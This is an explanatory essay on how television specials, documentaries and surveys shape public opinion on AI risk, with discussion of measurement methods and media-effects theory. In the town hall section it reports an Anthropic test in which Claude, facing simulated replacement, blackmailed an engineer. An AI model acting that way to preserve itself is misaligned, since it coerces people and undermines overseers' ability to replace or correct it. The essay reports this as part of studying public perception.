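# How Popular Media Shapes Public Opinion on AI Risk, and Whether First Impressions Last

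## What is being asked, and how media effects are measured

Television specials, documentaries, podcasts and news reports have introduced large audiences to the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 September 2024, the American network ABC aired *AI and the Future of Us*, an hour-long prime-time special in which the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey interviewed technology executives, critics of the industry and the director of the FBI. In *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'*, ABC promised "a serious, entertaining and meaningful base for every viewer to understand AI". In an interview that day, Good Morning America's *Oprah Winfrey discusses her experience using AI* (2024), Winfrey spoke of being "the surrogate viewer". The broadcast is a useful example because almost every difficulty in measuring media effects applies to it.

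AI risk, as the term appears below, means the possible harms of AI, from present ones such as job loss and fraud to human extinction. Existential risk is the extreme end of that range: human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. A person's first exposure is their first encounter with the claim that AI could be dangerous, in whatever medium. Whether a programme like Winfrey's shapes opinion on AI risk comes down to four questions:

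- Does a presentation change opinion at all?
- By how much?
- For how long?
- Does the presentation a person meets first have a hold that later ones lack?

These are easy to confuse. Someone who traces their worry about AI to the Winfrey special may be right. But they might have started worrying a month later anyway because of a news story, or they might have watched the special because they were already worried.

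### What a programme can change

"Opinion" also covers several different things. A programme can make people aware of a risk, or change how likely they think it is, how much it matters to them compared with other issues, or which policies they support. Each of these needs a separate question, and a programme often affects some without affecting the others.

Awareness is the most basic thing surveys measure. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* measures it by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers without prompting counts as aware. The share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The sample was 300 people from an online panel, and the Observatory calls its method rough. Even a perfect version of the question would not measure how likely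 people think extinction from AI is, since a respondent can list AI and still think it very unlikely.

A survey question about how likely a harm is may also measure how bad people think it would be. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) began with one item on how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that this item might mix up the two judgments, so in later surveys they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

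An issue's importance to a person depends on what else is on their mind. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of Americans gave an answer under the heading "Advancement of computers/technology" when asked to name the country's top problem, compared with 30% for government and poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. Respondents could name more than one problem, so they could mention AI as well as inflation. The 1% is inexact because Gallup has no separate category for AI, but EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs also came well ahead of AI. It is much easier to agree that something is worrying than to bring it up unprompted, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that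 73% of people were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

That gap has political consequences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public does not see an issue as pressing, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. A programme could persuade millions of people that AI is dangerous and still have little effect on legislation if they ranked the issue near the bottom of their priorities.

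Support for a policy tends to go with perceived risk, but the two can change separately over time. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more strongly, which is a correlation across people at one moment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a survey of American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. These last two changes are small enough to be chance.

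A single reading session can produce a similar split. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks, and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test. After reading, these participants were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers, and on how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm, barely changed. On loss of human control, which is central to the existential-risk argument, the data were too limited to show whether views changed. The fall in confidence about safety testing is less certain than the change in views of AI's effect on society, because Hou and colleagues used different safety-testing questions before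 and after the reading.

### The vocabulary of media effects

Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which subjects people consider important. Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects weigh more in the audience's judgement. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe this as the difference between "whether we think about an issue and how we think about ...". They suggest that mere exposure to coverage may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably requires people to pay attention.

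Scheufele and Tewksbury also complain that researchers often use the word "framing" for differences in content. By their standard, an experiment that compares headlines about extinction and biased software is comparing two topics rather than two framings of one topic. Hou and colleagues' main comparison is closer to framing in the strict sense because they wrote up the same facts twice, once with language that attributes thoughts and decisions to AI systems and once without it.

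The remaining terms concern order and time. When two messages conflict, a primacy effect occurs if the earlier one has more influence, and a recency effect occurs if the later one does. Belief perseverance occurs when people keep a belief after the evidence for it is gone, and it does not require a second, opposing message. For example, a viewer might see an alarming demonstration of AI on television, later learn that the producers staged it, and remain just as alarmed.

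### How researchers measure an effect

The cheapest design is the pre-post study, in which researchers question the same people before and after a message, often with no comparison group. Suppose 14% of a programme's viewers name AI as a likely cause of human extinction before watching it, and 20% do afterwards. That rise alone doesn't show that the programme changed their views. To help isolate its effect, researchers can add a comparison group of similar people who answer the same questions at the same times but watch something else.

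| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 14% | 20% | +6 points |
| Comparison group | 14% | 16% | +2 points |
| Effect of the programme | | | 4 points |

The comparison group's answers also shifted by 2 points, perhaps because the questions made people think about extinction or because of something in the news that week. The viewers' answers would presumably have shifted by the same 2 points without the programme. The remaining 4 points are the treatment effect, which is the difference a message makes, measured against similar people who did not receive it. A pre-post study of the viewers alone would have given an effect of 6 points.

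Two studies measured a change in opinion without comparing it with the change in a control group. Hou and colleagues tested whether the change among their Doomsday readers differed from zero, although they could have compared it with the change in four other groups that read neutral material. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. The surveys took place immediately before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Hardly any news could reach the audience in that time, so news is unlikely to explain a change in their views. But answering the same questions twice could still have affected their answers.

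In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign who receives the message. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other in age, politics and prior worry, and even in traits nobody thought to measure. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can therefore read a difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the message plus some random noise. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some people saw headlines about existential risks, others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. These experiments are less realistic than ordinary media use, because reading five headlines for a survey differs from choosing to watch Oprah Winfrey for an evening.

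Neither design measures how long an effect lasts unless researchers question the same people again. Panel studies do this days, months or years later. In Annenberg's panel survey, 1,241 of the 1,330 people in the spring wave answered again in the summer. The survey can show that people changed their minds about data centres but not what changed them, because nobody assigned a message to some respondents and withheld it from others. To measure how long a message's effect lasts, researchers need both random assignment and a later interview. They can then calculate persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If the 4-point effect in the invented example had shrunk to 1 point after a month, persistence at one month would be 25%.

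### Reading the numbers

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Going from 16% to 20% is a rise of 4 percentage points, but also a 25% increase, since 4 is a quarter of 16. Headline writers can use either figure. Effects on shares of people appear below in percentage points.

Every survey effect is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With 1,000 people in each group of the invented example, the difference between the later answers (20% against 16%) has an interval from about 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. With 300 in each group, the interval is about −2 to 10. This includes zero, so the smaller study's results would be consistent with the programme having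 no effect.

Following the same people over time can measure a change in opinion more precisely than comparing separate samples. When Annenberg Public Policy Center analysts treated the two waves of their panel as separate samples, they estimated that opposition to data centres rose by 11.8 points, with a confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. When they tracked each person's answers, they estimated a rise of 12.5 points, with a narrower interval, from 9.0 to 16.1. However, confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. A badly worded question or an unrepresentative sample can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

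Many studies record answers on a scale, but not always the same one. Hoes and Gilardi used both a five-point and a ten-point scale, and a shift of 0.3 points is a larger change on the shorter one. To compare such results, researchers often express them in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, and a message raises the average by 0.5. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 58% of it.

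### Who watches, and what they think they should answer

Comparing people who watched the Winfrey special with people who did not would not isolate its effect, because viewers chose to watch and may already have held different opinions. The Harvard audience shows how large such differences can be. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was, and the median answer was around 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023 to a very similar question, though theirs did not include the assumption that development proceeds largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Anyone who compared this audience with the public only after the talk would have attributed to the speaker a gap that already existed.

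Self-selection can also mislead in the other direction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy users of AI had heard at least a moderate amount about it, against 53% of non-users. Heavy users were also less pessimistic, with 29% expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 54% of non-users. Comparing people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard little might therefore suggest that coverage makes people less pessimistic, when the difference is actually due to who uses AI. Researchers can adjust for usage, age or education if they have measured them, but prior interest in a subject is hard to measure after the fact.

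Random assignment solves this problem, but an experiment can still make an effective message look weak. If both groups have already absorbed the message from the news, showing it to one of them again will make little difference, even though it may have changed minds the first time. This earlier exposure is called pretreatment.

People may also give the answers they think researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and telling some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even offering money for the expected answer changed responses in only some of the experiments. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that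 the distortion appears limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

This is reassuring about strangers who answer a questionnaire alone at a screen and see only one version of the material, but less so about the Harvard event. There the audience spent an hour in a room with Nate Soares, a co-author of the study who argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and then answered the same questions again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure without removing it. A comparison group at an unrelated lecture would not have ruled out social pressure either, since its members would not have heard a speaker argue for a view on AI risk.

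## What mass audiences have been shown about AI

### The 2024 special

Winfrey's special was a run of short interviews. ABC gave it the slot from 8:00 to 9:03 on a Thursday evening and put it on the streaming service Hulu the next day. Without advertisements it lasts 45 minutes and 33 seconds, according to ABC's *AI and the Future of Us* (2024). Before the broadcast the network announced these guests and subjects:

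| Guest | Who they were | Announced subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT | How AI works, and the responsibility of the people who run AI companies |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | Gains in science, health and education, and the effect on jobs |
| Marques Brownlee | Technology reviewer on YouTube | Demonstrations of what AI can do |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | Co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the industry | The risks of "powerful and superintelligent AI" |
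| Christopher Wray | Director of the FBI | How criminals and foreign adversaries use AI |
| Marilynne Robinson | Novelist | AI's threat to human values, and how people might resist its convenience |

Altman's interview came first, Brownlee's around the middle and Robinson's last. A reviewer for the entertainment site Laughing Place estimated that night that each interview lasted about five minutes. If so, Harris and Raskin, whom ABC had booked to talk about AI more capable than people, had roughly a ninth of the programme. Timelines, history montages and clips of ordinary people describing how they use AI filled much of the remaining time.

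Winfrey began by warning viewers that "AI is still beyond our control and to a great extent … our understanding," as quoted in Cape Argus' *AI risks and realities* (2024). The critic Omar Gallaga reports in Book and Film Globe's *Oprah Meets AI* that she also admitted at the start that AI had "bedazzled" her. She pressed Altman hard and called him perhaps the most dangerous man in the world, which he did not like. He replied that he was talking to people in government every few days about the dangers, and that AI's usefulness would outweigh its drawbacks.

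One of Altman's answers came close to the core of the existential-risk argument. MediaPost's *Key takeaways from Oprah Winfrey's AI special*, based on a preview from ABC, reports that Winfrey asked whether AI is developing too quickly. Altman's example of "too fast" was a system better at AI research than all of OpenAI, which someone could order to improve itself at the push of a button. Many people who fear human extinction from AI start from that scenario. Viewers new to the idea would have heard it as a hypothetical from the head of a company building such systems.

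Brownlee's segment was far more concrete. He asked Winfrey for a phrase, and seconds later a copy of his voice recited "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers". ABC bleeped Winfrey's response. Gates said AI would be more important than the personal computer, the phone and the internet. The hoped-for benefits were mostly medical and educational, and the Laughing Place reviewer found the prospect of faster research into cures thrilling.

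Near the end, Robinson told Winfrey that "we're not enough in love with our own existence" and that she thought the people in charge of AI took a dim view of what it means to be human. Winfrey then said to the camera that people could adapt to AI but would need to be more alert to what is real and what is not, and that "the stakes for all of us could not be higher".

The number of people who watched the special is unknown. ABC's press page for it has the August 2024 announcement but no ratings, and there appears to be no public figure from Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences. Winfrey spoke of "the other millions of people who are watching", but she said this on the morning of the broadcast, before it aired.

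### The dispute over the guests

Criticism of the special began two weeks before it aired. In *How Oprah will screw up the AI story*, the technology writer Dash (2024) made predictions from the guest list alone and concluded that Winfrey was "making a commercial for some AI vendors". Dash objected that Altman and Gates had a financial interest in the products under discussion, and that a programme built around them would leave out the harms that embarrass their companies. According to Gallaga, others in the technology press made similar objections, and some expected Winfrey to say little about AI's dangers, as they thought she had done with those of weight-loss drugs in an earlier special.

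Some of Dash's predictions can be compared with ABC's announcement and with what reviewers saw:

- Dash expected the threats to be either the replacement of people in creative jobs or "contrived future scenarios" such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This was too narrow. The programme did cover superintelligence, but the FBI director talked about crime, Brownlee demonstrated voice cloning and Gates discussed the job market as a whole.
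- Any discussion of AGI would rely entirely on definitions set by companies like OpenAI. Harris and Raskin make this doubtful, since they appeared as critics from outside the companies. Whose definition they used is another matter.
- Nobody would speak for labour. ABC's list contains no union representative, so this looks right, although the clips of ordinary people may have included workers talking about their jobs.
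- State-led AI projects would come up only as an arms race with China. Gallaga does mention a "global AI arms race" in describing Altman's interview, which fits the prediction without proving the "only".
- The programme would end in feel-good reassurance. It ended with a novelist's warning and with Winfrey's line about the stakes.

Dash also predicted that there would be no mention of the use of people's data without consent, the use of AI to select military targets, or the legal duty to sell software that works reliably. The reviews don't mention any of these, but this is weak evidence that Dash was right, because a short review leaves out most of what is in the work it reviews.

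The favourable reviewers thought the programme had answered its critics. Gallaga conceded that an hour of prime time was a "major validating moment" for the industry, but he found that Winfrey set out serious fears and asked tough questions. He called it somewhat miraculous that she made a sprawling subject understandable to people with no technical background. The Laughing Place reviewer called the special "the scariest movie I've seen all year" and also "the perfect morsel of a lesson". Digital Watch's *Experts warn of AI dangers in Oprah Winfrey special* describes a discussion largely about risks and ethical concerns. Before the broadcast, the futurist Tucker welcomed the guest list in *Oprah's AI Special Reveals Where Humanity is Headed* because it included "some of its toughest critics" alongside the executives.

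Other critics also objected to the special after seeing it. In re:verb's *re:joinder* (2024), a podcast episode from October, two hosts who study rhetoric played clips from it and criticised its "mystifying rhetorical hype tropes", a charge they directed at Harris, Raskin and the FBI director as well as Altman and Gates. They also objected to the programme's focus on some parts of the debate while it glossed over others. They warmed to one guest, Robinson, who prompted them to reflect that the difficulty of human work is often the point of it.

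The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they were judging different things. Gallaga and the Laughing Place reviewer asked whether the programme frightened people and challenged the executives, and it did both. Dash and the re:verb hosts cared more about whose account of AI the audience would absorb. A programme can pass the first test and do badly on the second, since "this technology may be too powerful to control" is alarming but also flattering to the people who sell it. Anyone measuring the special's effect would therefore need to ask viewers separately how dangerous they think AI is, how capable they think it is, and whether they trust the companies.

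Winfrey's views before the broadcast were mixed. She told Good Morning America, "I don't think we should be scared," and said she expected AI to change life in unimaginable ways "for the good". In the same interview, she said the country needed to act before AI damaged or destroyed many lives, and that she did not want a repeat of what happened with social media. Quartz also reported her saying that people would have to develop a "suspicion muscle" against scams, that she doubted lawmakers would regulate AI "until it's too late", and that she hoped the Altman interview "will be an alert".

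### The 2026 town hall

Eighteen months later Winfrey returned to the subject with a studio audience. The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job* opens more sharply, with her asking, "How could AI physically eliminate the human race?" The occasion was a new documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which the audience had just watched. It was due in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Harris and Raskin were again guests, this time for most of the programme. Altman appeared only in clips from the film, and Gates did not appear.

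In a note to its own release of the recording on 9 April, Center for Humane Technology's *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026), the group calls the 2024 special an "introduction" and says the new conversation "goes much deeper", into what it regards as a "profoundly anti-human future". Harris and Raskin founded the group, so this is their side's description. But the running order bears out at least the difference in emphasis:

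| Subject in the 2026 town hall | Minutes (approximate) |
|---|---|
| The film, audience reactions and an interview with its director | 12 |
| Harris and Raskin on how AI works, the race between companies, loss of control and extinction | 16 |
| Jobs | 3 |
| Racial and other bias | 3 |
| Fake nude images made with AI, and the lessons of social media | 9 |
| Chatbots as confidants, and two suicides | 13 |
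| Benefits on a farm and in a cancer clinic | 6 |
| What people should do | 8 |

Even here, the direct answer to the extinction question takes only a little over three minutes. Harris and Raskin started with a danger short of extinction. They said AI is already better than almost all people at writing code, so it is becoming good at hacking and could shut down electricity, water, hospitals and transport everywhere at once. They then argued by analogy that people who build a highway pave over an anthill without hating ants, and that a chimpanzee could never have predicted nuclear weapons. On this view, a superintelligence's plans would be beyond human imagination, so it is no objection that nobody can say exactly how it would kill everyone. A sceptic could reply that this argument makes the danger hard to test, since any failure to describe the danger counts in the argument's favour. Nobody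 in the studio made this point, although Winfrey did tell her guests that "regular folks" find extinction difficult to take in.

To illustrate loss of control, Harris and Raskin cited an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic gave Claude access to the simulated emails of an invented company. The emails showed that engineers planned to replace the model and that the lead engineer was having an affair, and Claude wrote an email to blackmail him. The audience heard that "the model thought to itself, well, I don't want to get exterminated". Hou and colleagues varied this kind of wording in their experiment on language that credits AI with thoughts, and here it makes the test sound like a scene from a thriller. Harris and Raskin did make clear that the emails were simulated.

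The longest stretch of the programme was about harms that people in the room had already experienced. A 16-year-old said that two years earlier a classmate had used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of her and eight friends. She and her mother went on to campaign for the Take It Down Act, the American law against such images. Another mother spoke about her 29-year-old daughter, who died by suicide and had confided in ChatGPT more fully than in her family. She was angry, but she also said that millions of people use chatbots in place of therapy and that it works for many of them.

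There were grateful users too. A woman who had lost her income and health care in a divorce used Claude to calm down before answering a difficult boss. A farmer from South Carolina used ChatGPT to log loads of peanuts and to learn what a slip clutch was so the men in the field wouldn't laugh at her. A former smoker said her surgeon would have waited three to six months before operating on a spot on her lung. He ran the scan through AI software, which rated the chance of cancer at eight out of ten, so he operated, and the spot was cancerous.

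Hoes and Gilardi could show one group headlines about extinction and another headlines about benefits, but Winfrey's town hall audience got an extinction scenario, a grieving mother and a successful cancer operation within about forty minutes. If the audience's views changed afterwards, it would be difficult to tell which part changed them, and the parts might have opposite effects.

The Laughing Place reviewer had noticed two "truly frightened" interviewees in the 2024 special with no visible plan for dealing with what frightened them. The 2026 guests, by contrast, asked for laws, international limits on uncontrollable AI, and a boycott. Harris and Raskin urged listeners to cancel subscriptions with less careful companies and to get their employers and church groups to do the same. Sinéad Bovell, a futurist who had predicted that most of today's jobs would vanish or change radically, told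 people to raise questions about AI at work. Winfrey was sceptical for much of the hour ("Isn't the horse already out of the barn?") but closed by giving her audience the "assignment" of telling everyone they knew to watch the film.

Winfrey also said her own views changed when she first heard Harris and Raskin speak, at a conference a couple of years earlier. She left as if "my head was blown", and "I started thinking differently about AI". This is one person's memory of a single talk, told while promoting the speakers' film appearance, but it is a first-hand account of the kind of effect people attribute to her own programmes. She later gave the two speakers a national audience twice, so persuading a broadcaster may matter more than persuading a thousand ordinary viewers.

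Winfrey devoted another episode of the podcast to two AI executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with several colleagues. According to Cockatoo's transcript, Winfrey told them she had asked Claude that morning for the most pressing question to put to its maker. Claude suggested one about Dario Amodei's view that AI has a meaningful chance of causing human extinction.

### The documentaries of 2026

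Daniel Roher, who won an Academy Award for *Navalny*, made *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. The film follows Roher as he tries to find out what kind of world his first child will grow up in. The cast listed in Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026) ranges from Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. Deborah Raji, who studies bias and other present harms, also appears. The film includes a wider range of opinion than the 2024 special and is more than twice as long. Of 57 critics' reviews, 49 were positive.

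The distributor, Focus Features, advertised both "explosive risks and revolutionary potential". Roher's invented word "apocaloptimist" expresses the same balance, and in the town hall he advised people to be sceptical of predictions of utopia and of doom within five years. But he also told Winfrey, "If you're not concerned, you're not paying attention." By October he sounded more worried. "I'm really scared," he said in Democracy Now!'s interview *The AI Doc* (2026), which noted that a number of AI-driven hacks had happened since the film came out.

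Unlike the special, this film has box-office figures that look audited. The Numbers' page *The AI Doc* (2026) records that it took $646,020 in 786 American cinemas on its opening weekend, fell 61% the next weekend, and had made $1,271,825 in total by 9 April. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions, or roughly one American in 3,000. People who pay to see a documentary about AI are also likely to be interested in it already, so the cinema release can hardly have moved national opinion directly.

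Streaming made a larger audience possible. The film went on sale for home viewing on 14 April and later reached the streaming service Peacock. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), dated 15 September, announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, a figure that measures how many people have access to the film rather than how many have watched it.

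The film also came with a campaign. On its page for *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology asks people who have seen the film "what now?" and offers them a discussion guide, seven principles for laws and product design, and a movement to join. The film's supporters therefore want viewers to back specific laws and take action, as well as to be aware of the danger.

Another 2026 documentary, *Ghost in the Machine* (Veatch, 2026), presents the AI industry and its ideas as the danger. Valerie Veatch traces AI through the history of technology and dwells on the support for eugenics among Silicon Valley's founders. The film's web address is "notaidoc", and she quotes a review there that credits it with "the power to burst the 'AI' bubble". It streams on PBS Documentaries' YouTube channel and on Amazon. Someone who first learned about AI risk from Veatch's film would start with a quite different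 idea of the problem from someone who began with Roher's, and might well regard talk of superintelligence as part of the industry's sales pitch.

By the autumn, documentary makers also had real incidents to work with. AceShowbiz's *Netflix Unveils Instadocs* (2026) describes *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute Netflix film about the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In 2024, Winfrey's guests had to ask viewers to imagine most of what might go wrong with advanced AI. A film about a real hack doesn't require this, although viewers still have to decide how much to generalize from one incident.

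### What nobody measured

No published study appears to have surveyed viewers of the special, the town hall or any of these films both before and after they watched. This would not have been hard, since Kestin and Soares did it with the audience of a Harvard book talk. Winfrey's studio audience watched *The AI Doc* together just before the recording, and a questionnaire at the door would have recorded how worried they were when they arrived.

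Winfrey called on two audience members at the start. Claire, who works on AI at the software company Salesforce, said she rarely thought about the ethics of AI from day to day and would now "think twice". Adam said he had come away with information "on both sides", was excited about what AI might do, and felt surer of what makes people special. "I do feel less scared," he said. Two people can't show how the whole audience reacted, but Adam's answer is a reason not to assume that a film full of frightening predictions leaves everyone more frightened.

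## Four views of what media does to opinion on AI risk

Because there are no before-and-after surveys of these programmes' and films' audiences, expectations about their influence rest on general theories of how people form opinions. Some writers on AI risk think a newcomer's first encounter with the subject largely settles their view of it. According to a long tradition in political science, media messages have small effects that soon fade. Others think opinion is shaped by years of repetition, or by events and personal experience that the media merely report. Much of the underlying theory comes from research on elections and television violence rather than on AI.

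### The first encounter sets opinion

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (February 2025), Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the AI safety forum LessWrong, urged advocates to stop trying to convince researchers, officials and heavy users of social media, and to inform the general public instead. The argument depends on the difference between framing and persuasion, which means giving people new beliefs or changing the ones they have. Ruthenis, summarising a paper on public opinion, writes that persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well and that framing works better on them. A failed attempt to persuade therefore makes the next attempt harder, because it teaches the listener something about the subject.

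Put together with the arguments of others who share the worry, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Newcomers have nothing to argue back with. Ruthenis thinks most of the public regard AI as chatbots and assume that people wrote all the code underneath by hand and control it fully. Someone in that position has no reply ready for the first person who tells them otherwise, or for the first person who tells them the danger is a fantasy.
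2. They form an overall judgement and forget what went into it.
3. They read later information through that judgement.
4. The judgement hardens once it becomes a mark of belonging to a political or social group.

Research on how voters judge candidates supports the second step. Lodge and colleagues (1995) proposed that people update an overall evaluation as information reaches them, and later cannot accurately recall the considerations behind it. Someone might be sure that fears about AI are overblown without remembering that the belief came from one bad podcast, in which case pointing out the podcast's mistakes would not change their mind.

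A running evaluation doesn't by itself give the first message more influence, though. Suppose a person starts out neutral, at 0, and a frightening documentary adds 2 points to their worry while a reassuring interview subtracts 1. The total is 1 in either order. The first message gains extra influence only in the third step, when the person's existing judgement changes how much a later message counts. If they give half weight to anything that contradicts their current view, they end up at 1.5 if they see the documentary first and at 0 if they see the interview first.

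LessWrong users call one version of this "idea inoculation" because hearing a weak form of an argument, like getting a vaccine, leaves people resistant to the strong form. In the discussion under *Idea Inoculation Inferential Distance*, a commenter says a quick or clumsy explanation leaves someone with a "cached misrepresentation", so when they hear the full argument years later, they mistake it for the version they already rejected. Another commenter, thinking of students, adds that people who have met a small version of an idea often lose interest in the rest because they believe they've "got it". Some communicators fear instead that viewers will learn that AI will be enormously powerful but not why it might be hard to control, and conclude that their own country should build it first.

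Seth Herd argues for the fourth step in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed journalists. He uses climate change as a warning. As evidence and expert opinion converged, he writes, half of the American public became considerably more sceptical that humans were causing it. Herd blames motivated reasoning and social reward. People enjoy agreeing with those around them, so supporting arguments come to mind more easily and contrary ones feel unpleasant to think about. He believed that public views on existential risk from AI were still weak and did not follow party lines. He therefore wanted to persuade the public gently before those views solidified, because a speaker who sounds 99% certain of doom gives listeners an easy excuse to stop listening.

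Gun control shows how a technical issue can become partisan. According to *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, American policymakers and experts mostly treated guns as a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus at its convention from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. After that, a person's position on guns became a sign of their identity. The post lists "media reframing with a new moral or symbolic narrative" among the things that can push a technical subject into party politics, along with dramatic events and social movements. On this account, a programme could persuade most of its viewers and still do lasting damage if it led people to associate concern about AI with one party.

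People who hold this view therefore worry about who reaches the public first. Ruthenis feared that, because of street protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, many people's first exposure to the subject would be "those crazy fringe protestors", and thought this would be "lethal" to later efforts. Dash had the opposite concern. He expected Winfrey's special to introduce the public to the subject in the industry's own terms.

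One reader of Ruthenis's post called the claim about protests a strong conclusion with no evidence, and Ruthenis conceded that the "intuitive model might be wrong". Another denied that researchers had closed their minds, saying they revise their views on AI risk all the time. Herd's own examples also fit the argument poorly. He reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, had grown more concerned about AI's dangers, and that Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast *EconTalk*, seemed nearly won over after being highly sceptical in earlier interviews. Both men already knew the arguments, so by Ruthenis's reasoning they should have been among the hardest people to move.

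### Effects are small and fade

Political scientists have doubted the power of the media since the 1940s, when Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University found that campaigns converted few American voters. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) connect this finding with the fact that many people at the time belonged to parties, churches and unions. Scholars concluded that people interpreted media messages with the help of those around them. In the "two-step flow" that Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld described in 1955, ideas pass from the media to locally respected people, and from them to everyone else.

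This became the "minimal effects" tradition. Larry Bartels recounts in *Messages Received* that even the spread of television did little to change the consensus, and he cites a 1976 study subtitled *The Myth of Television Power in National Elections*. He also raises the possibility that effects are "more fugitive than minimal", meaning that they exist but researchers have failed to detect them. He thought this was partly because of poor measurement of what people had actually watched.

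Television can have minimal effects on persuasion and still influence the public in other ways. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder recall that repeated weak results discouraged researchers, who turned to agenda-setting. A modern defender of the minimal-effects view can accept that Winfrey got people talking about AI and still doubt that she changed many minds about how dangerous it is.

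John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, from his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, gives the most precise account of why an effect might appear and then shrink. Its basic unit is a "consideration", which is any reason that could push a person towards one answer or another. "The head of the FBI looked worried" is a consideration, and so is "it helped my doctor". The model has three stages:

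1. **Receive.** A person has to come across a message and understand it. People who follow a subject closely receive more messages about it.
2. **Accept.** People resist messages that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A voter who dislikes regulation may accept a warning about AI if nothing in it suggests that regulation is where the argument leads.
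3. **Sample.** When an interviewer asks a question, the person doesn't look up a stored opinion. They average the considerations that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind fastest.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) used this idea to explain why the same person often gives different answers to the same question at different times. They argue that most people are conflicted about most political issues and respond with "whatever ideas are at the top of their heads". Zaller's chapter *Basic Processes of "Attitude Change"* therefore describes a change of opinion as a shift in the balance of considerations, rather than a conversion from one fixed attitude to another.

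An invented example shows how this changes a programme's effect. A viewer has ten considerations about AI, four worrying and six reassuring, and answers any question from whichever four come to mind. A documentary adds two worrying ones. Immediately afterwards, those two are certain to come to mind, along with two drawn at random from the original ten. A month later, the documentary's points are no more likely to come to mind than any others. Then two reassuring news stories appear, which everyone sees and accepts.

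| | Viewer: average share of worrying considerations in the answer | Similar person who missed the documentary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Straight after | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| A month later | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| After two reassuring stories | 43% | 33% | about 10 points |

Two-thirds of the effect disappears within the month, although the viewer has forgotten nothing, because that part was only a change in what came to mind first. By the last row, the viewer's worry is almost back to its starting level, but still about 10 points higher than it would have been without the documentary. This difference also shrinks if people forget some of what they saw or receive dozens more messages.

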